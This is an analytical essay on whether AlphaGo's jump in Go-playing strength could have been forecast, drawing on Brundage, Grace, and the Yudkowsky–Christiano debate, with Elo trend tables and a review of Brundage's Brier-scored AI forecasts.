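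Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much extra training compute can replace compute used during play. He trained many AlphaZero-style programs of different sizes to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. With ten times more training compute, a program could reach the same strength using about one-fifteenth of the playing compute. At that rate, a hundred times more training compute would cut playing compute by a factor of about 225, far more than the reduction in hardware between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero. Jones used boards no larger than nine by nine, so the rate for full-sized Go may be quite different. But his result shows that a fall in playing compute is, by itself, poor evidence of a better algorithm.

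The computation needed for training soon fell. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, an open-source program that also learns from self-play. After 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, it surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero, which had trained on about 2,000 GPUs for around two weeks. Wu reported a 50-fold reduction in computation. Large amounts of hardware had produced these results early, and within two years better methods had made most of it unnecessary. Part of KataGo's reduction came from Go-specific inputs and training targets, the kind of human knowledge that Brundage wanted to count separately from progress in general methods.

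## Whether the jump could have been foreseen, and the lessons for forecasting

Hardware, data and effort help to explain AlphaGo's strength in hindsight. Brundage also argued that people could have predicted some improvement beyond the old trend, and that the experts' surprise was poor evidence of a breakthrough.

### What people had predicted

Forecasts for Go had long been pessimistic. According to *Notch one more for computers*, a 1997 New York Times article suggested that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat humans at Go. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov at chess two months earlier.

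Monte Carlo tree search shortened these estimates. In *How long until a computer beats a pro*, a message to the computer Go mailing list, Bob Hearn of Dartmouth College extrapolated that a program would need 32 more years to beat a professional. He assumed the search method would not improve, and thought better methods might save a decade. The result seemed too long to him, because his intuition was about ten years.

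Ten years remained a common guess. Coulom gave that estimate to Wired in 2014. It was also the usual view in Japan before AlphaGo, according to *ディープラーニングを用いたコンピュータ囲碁* (2016), an article in a Japanese computing magazine.

Brundage contrasted these with several more optimistic forecasts. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer, extended the trend in programs' playing strength and predicted that they would overtake the best humans in four years. In January 2015 Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling said five years at most. Alex Champandard, who worked on AI for games, reported that experts at a gathering around the same time agreed a concerted effort by Google or someone else could speed up progress.

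Brundage had also made his own forecast, tweeting on 6 January 2015 that DeepMind would "prob make some big progress on Go" in 2015–2016. He based this on a late 2014 paper, partly by DeepMind researchers, that applied deep learning to the game. The tweet is good evidence that an outsider could see the project coming, because it is public, dated and names the company, but Brundage didn't specify how big the progress would be. Bowling's answer is less informative, because an upper limit of five years fits almost any date before 2020, and Brundage reported the answer from memory a year later.

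Brundage thought the experts' surprise was to be expected. He argued that nobody had polled experts on Go rigorously, that expert opinion about AI had a poor record, and that forecasts based on models generally beat intuition. He called the evidence that experts generally expected a ten-year wait "cherry-picked and unscientific". But his own examples were one extrapolation, one conversation, one gathering and some tweets, and he picked them after learning the result. Hearn's message is also a counterexample to Brundage's point about models, because Hearn's intuition was much more accurate than his calculation.

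### A trend that had stalled

The best measurement of the trend before AlphaGo is in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013). Go programs had improved by about one handicap stone a year for three decades, and better hardware could account for around half of this. The early part of the record is weak because early programs seldom played in human tournaments, so they had no ratings and estimates of their strength are partly guesswork (Grace, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*).

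Progress was faster than this when Yamashita made his forecast. According to *Computers are very good at the game of Go*, Zen's rank on the KGS server rose from 1 dan in 2009 to 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. A straight line through the 2009 and 2012 ranks reaches about 9 dan in 2015, which is top professional level on the scale computer-go.info uses. Yamashita forecast about the same date.

But programs then hardly improved between about 2012 and 2015, according to Araki's (2017) doctoral thesis on computer Go, *囲碁に対する2つの情報工学的アプローチ*. A program had beaten a professional with a four-stone handicap in 2012, but a year later the professional player O Meien (2013) wrote in *見通せない向こう側になにかがありそう* that the gap to the top players had not narrowed, and he doubted that the existing approach would ever close it. In April 2015 the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (2015) still put programs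 at amateur 5 to 6 dan. A month earlier, a program had again beaten a leading professional with four stones but had been clearly outclassed with three.

Brundage acknowledged the slowdown and said it would probably have led Yamashita to revise his forecast, but he still counted the original forecast as only one year off. That was generous in February 2016, when AlphaGo had not yet played Lee Sedol. Grace dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, which would make Yamashita's forecast two years early. More importantly, the trend Yamashita had extended did not continue. His date was nearly right because DeepMind made up for the slowdown with methods his extrapolation did not include.

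### How far ahead of the trend

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and writes about the risks of advanced AI, reached the opposite conclusion to Brundage's. On the day DeepMind announced the result, he wrote on Facebook that AlphaGo had come at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go, and he credited this observation to the *Nature* paper. But the paper's abstract reports only that people had expected the feat to be at least a decade away, not that there was a measured trend.

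Yudkowsky was mainly interested in what the result implied about intelligence. The search methods that work in chess fail in Go, and human masters learn the game largely by intuition. He reasoned that if a neural network could acquire something similar, human intelligence might not be very complicated, and existing algorithms might already contain parts of its foundation. He had earlier told people privately that a sharp jump in a neural network's Go ability would be a warning sign. He also took AlphaGo as evidence that a new algorithm can produce a sudden gain in capability, contrary to the view that progress always follows a smooth exponential curve.

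Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes a later argument by Yudkowsky that bears on Brundage's. Yudkowsky accepts that AlphaGo contained very little innovation compared with earlier AI technology, but says its many technical forerunners "wouldn't be smooth precursors on a graph of Go-playing ability". On this view, the jump was real even if AlphaGo's ideas were a modest advance, and showing that they were modest shows that modest advances can cause large jumps.

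Whether AlphaGo was a decade ahead depends on the trend used for comparison. AlphaGo Fan was 1,211 Elo points above Crazy Stone, or a little over five amateur ranks. Zen had risen by only one rank between 2012 and 2015, and at that pace five ranks would have taken 15 years. Yudkowsky's estimate of a decade is therefore reasonable if the recent trend is used. But AlphaGo was only a few years ahead of the long-run trend of about one stone a year, as Brundage had allowed.

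Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to advance fairly continuously, made a similar calculation in a September 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, which the two published with Cotra as a transcript. He first measured progress in handicap stones. By his count, AlphaGo Fan was four or five stones stronger than the programs of 2012, and extra computing during play explained one of those stones. This was close to the old rate of one stone a year, so he saw no big discontinuity in reaching the level of the best humans. He put the later AlphaGo Zero about five or six years ahead of that trend.

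Yudkowsky objected to measuring progress in stones. He said Elo was the obvious measure, and that switching to stones raised the worry that somebody had searched for a metric that made the past look predictable. Christiano replied that his graph of Go progress predated AlphaGo, and that by "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points. But when he repeated the calculation in Elo, the gap grew. He put the old rate at 200 points a year and AlphaGo Zero about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which meant 16 years of progress in five years, or 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least two years for hardware, and some more because games between versions of the same program exaggerate rating differences. His final estimate was about ten years, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5".

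The table applies the same method to each version of AlphaGo. It uses Crazy Stone's rating of 1,929 for the best program of 2012, because programs had barely improved between then and AlphaGo, and it subtracts nothing for hardware.

| Version | Year | Elo above 2012 level | Years of progress at 200 Elo a year | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 2015 | 1,211 | 6 | 3 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 2016 | 1,810 | 9 | 5 |
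| AlphaGo Master | 2017 | 2,929 | 15 | 10 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | 3,256 | 16 | 11 |

The program Brundage wrote about was therefore the least surprising of the four. Most of the departure from the long-run trend came in the two years after his post.

Deducting the effect of hardware does not always make AlphaGo look closer to the trend. If hardware produced half of the old progress, better algorithms had been adding only about 100 points a year, and what remains of AlphaGo's lead after the deduction should be compared with that rate. The one-GPU version was 252 points above Crazy Stone, or two and a half years of algorithmic progress in three years, slightly below the trend. The eight-GPU version was 961 points above it, or nearly ten years of progress in the same time. Whether AlphaGo beat the adjusted trend therefore depends on which machine makes the comparison fair.

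### Whether anyone could have foreseen the investment

Christiano argued that AlphaGo's rapid jump was possible because there had been "extremely little investment in playing better go" before it. AlphaGo involved far more engineering than any earlier Go program, so it was no surprise that even a prototype won. He expected such jumps to become rarer as a technology grows more important, because competitors will already have spent heavily on the easy improvements.

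This develops Brundage's point about effort into a general theory and identifies a weakness in extrapolation. Grace had reasoned that the number of people working on a problem probably stays roughly stable over a few years. Under that assumption, a forecaster can extend a performance trend without measuring effort, but the assumption failed when DeepMind started working on Go.

Yudkowsky doubted that foresighted investors would smooth out progress, even where the stakes are high. During the debate, markets were falling over the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company, even though he had been reading about them for several weeks. He argued that if traders react that late, companies may also be late to invest in AI. Christiano pointed out that the fall was small, about 1.5% after a 2.5% drift over the previous two weeks.

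The investment explanation also has a problem as a forecasting method. Anyone can look back at a jump, find that somebody spent more money, and call the result normal for that amount of money. To have predicted the jump, a forecaster would have needed a view in advance on whether the money would arrive. If p is the probability that a rich laboratory takes up the problem, the chance of success by a given date is

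P(success) = p × P(success if it does) + (1 − p) × P(success if it doesn't).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster in early 2014 gave a Go program a 40% chance of beating a professional by the end of 2015 if a rich laboratory tried, and a 2% chance otherwise. If the forecaster put the chance of such an attempt at 25%, the overall chance would be 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.02, or 11.5%, and AlphaGo's victory would have been fairly surprising. Learning that DeepMind had started work would have raised the estimate to 40%, without any change in the forecaster's beliefs about algorithms.

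Some news of the investment in Go was available by early 2015. DeepMind researchers had contributed to the 2014 Go paper, Brundage had drawn the right conclusion from it, and the experts Champandard described had named Google as a company that could accelerate progress. The investment was therefore foreseeable at least a year ahead, but how much it would achieve was not, and nobody Brundage cites had estimated that.

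Outsiders also saw less of the progress than DeepMind did. Issawiki's page raises the question of whether DeepMind, too, saw a sudden jump in Go strength. The program that beat Fan Hui was DeepMind's version 13, so its developers may have seen a series of smaller improvements where the public saw one leap.

Yudkowsky's position did not lead to a better forecast either. In 2017 he wrote that he would not have predicted AlphaGo, and that he had lost money betting against the speed of its gains. In 2021 Christiano pressed him for short-term predictions that would distinguish their views, and complained that Yudkowsky didn't seem to have any.

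### Brundage's own forecasts

Brundage had called for regular, quantitative forecasts of AI progress, and in January 2017 he published a set for the coming year with a probability for each. A year later he graded them with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome:

B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given to forecast i, and oᵢ is 1 if it came true and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, because each forecast is off by 0.5 whatever happens, and 0.5² is 0.25.

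Brundage scored 0.22, which he called better than chance, "but barely". His calculation includes a forecast he had declared void, and leaving it out improves the score to 0.21. Four of the remaining 11 forecasts failed. He had expected superhuman play at the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an impressive result in transfer learning (using what a system has learned on one task to help with another), human-level speech recognition, and a deep-learning program among the top three in a StarCraft tournament. All four errors overestimated progress. He noted that this was partly because some of his forecasts set a minimum but no maximum, so they could fail only by overestimating progress.

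His review partly supports what he had written about experts and models. Forecasts based on quantitative trends did better than those based on his impression of which research areas were popular. In 2016 he had warned against trusting pessimistic experts on Go, but he thought he had deferred too much to a few optimistic experts on speech recognition and Montezuma's Revenge.

The successful trend-based forecasts were mostly about Atari games. One of them was Brundage's forecast of a median score of 300–500%, which Ape-X reached only with extra computation. He got this range by extending the trend on a graph by eye, and he gave it an 80% chance. Researchers train a separate copy of one learning program on each of about 50 games and score each copy on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the level of a professional games tester. The median is the middle score across the games.

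Ape-X ran many copies of the game at once and sent the most useful experiences to a central learner. It raised the best median score from about 150% at the end of 2016 to 434%, a gain of 284 percentage points. On comparable resources, a system called Rainbow reached 223%, a gain of only 73 points. Roughly a quarter of Ape-X's gain was therefore available without the extra resources.

Marc Bellemare, an Atari researcher who helped with the grading, said that comparing Ape-X with earlier systems mainly measured "the availability of resources to AI researchers". But he added that getting a method to work on a large distributed system can be an achievement. Getting AlphaGo to work on its cluster was one too.

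The verdict on Brundage's forecasting depends on whether the comparison holds computing power equal. Bellemare thought all three Atari score forecasts would have failed at equal computing power. Counting them as false raises the Brier score from 0.21 to about 0.30, which is worse than the score from assigning 50% to every forecast. The extrapolations succeeded because laboratories kept increasing their resources, as they had while the trend was forming. Brundage had predicted the combined effect of better algorithms and more spending, without saying how much he expected from each.

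Brundage's earlier success in forecasting Atari scores needs a similar qualification. In May 2016 he predicted a median score of 190–250% by the end of that year, and he later judged that this had been about right. But according to the 2018 review, the best 2016 result was about 250% only for systems that researchers had tuned separately for each game. Without that tuning, it was about 150%, well below his range.

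Even a forecast that specifies its inputs can be hard to grade if researchers don't report those inputs clearly. Brundage gave a 70% chance that a program would match A3C, a 2016 system, using only 5% as much training data. He and Bellemare agreed to judge the forecast by a program called Rainbow, but the A3C paper didn't clearly state how much data A3C had used. Bellemare first assumed 320 million frames of play, which meant that Rainbow had needed 7–8% as much and the forecast was false. He then worked out from other published results that A3C had probably used about a billion frames, which meant that Rainbow had needed less than 3% as much and the forecast was true.
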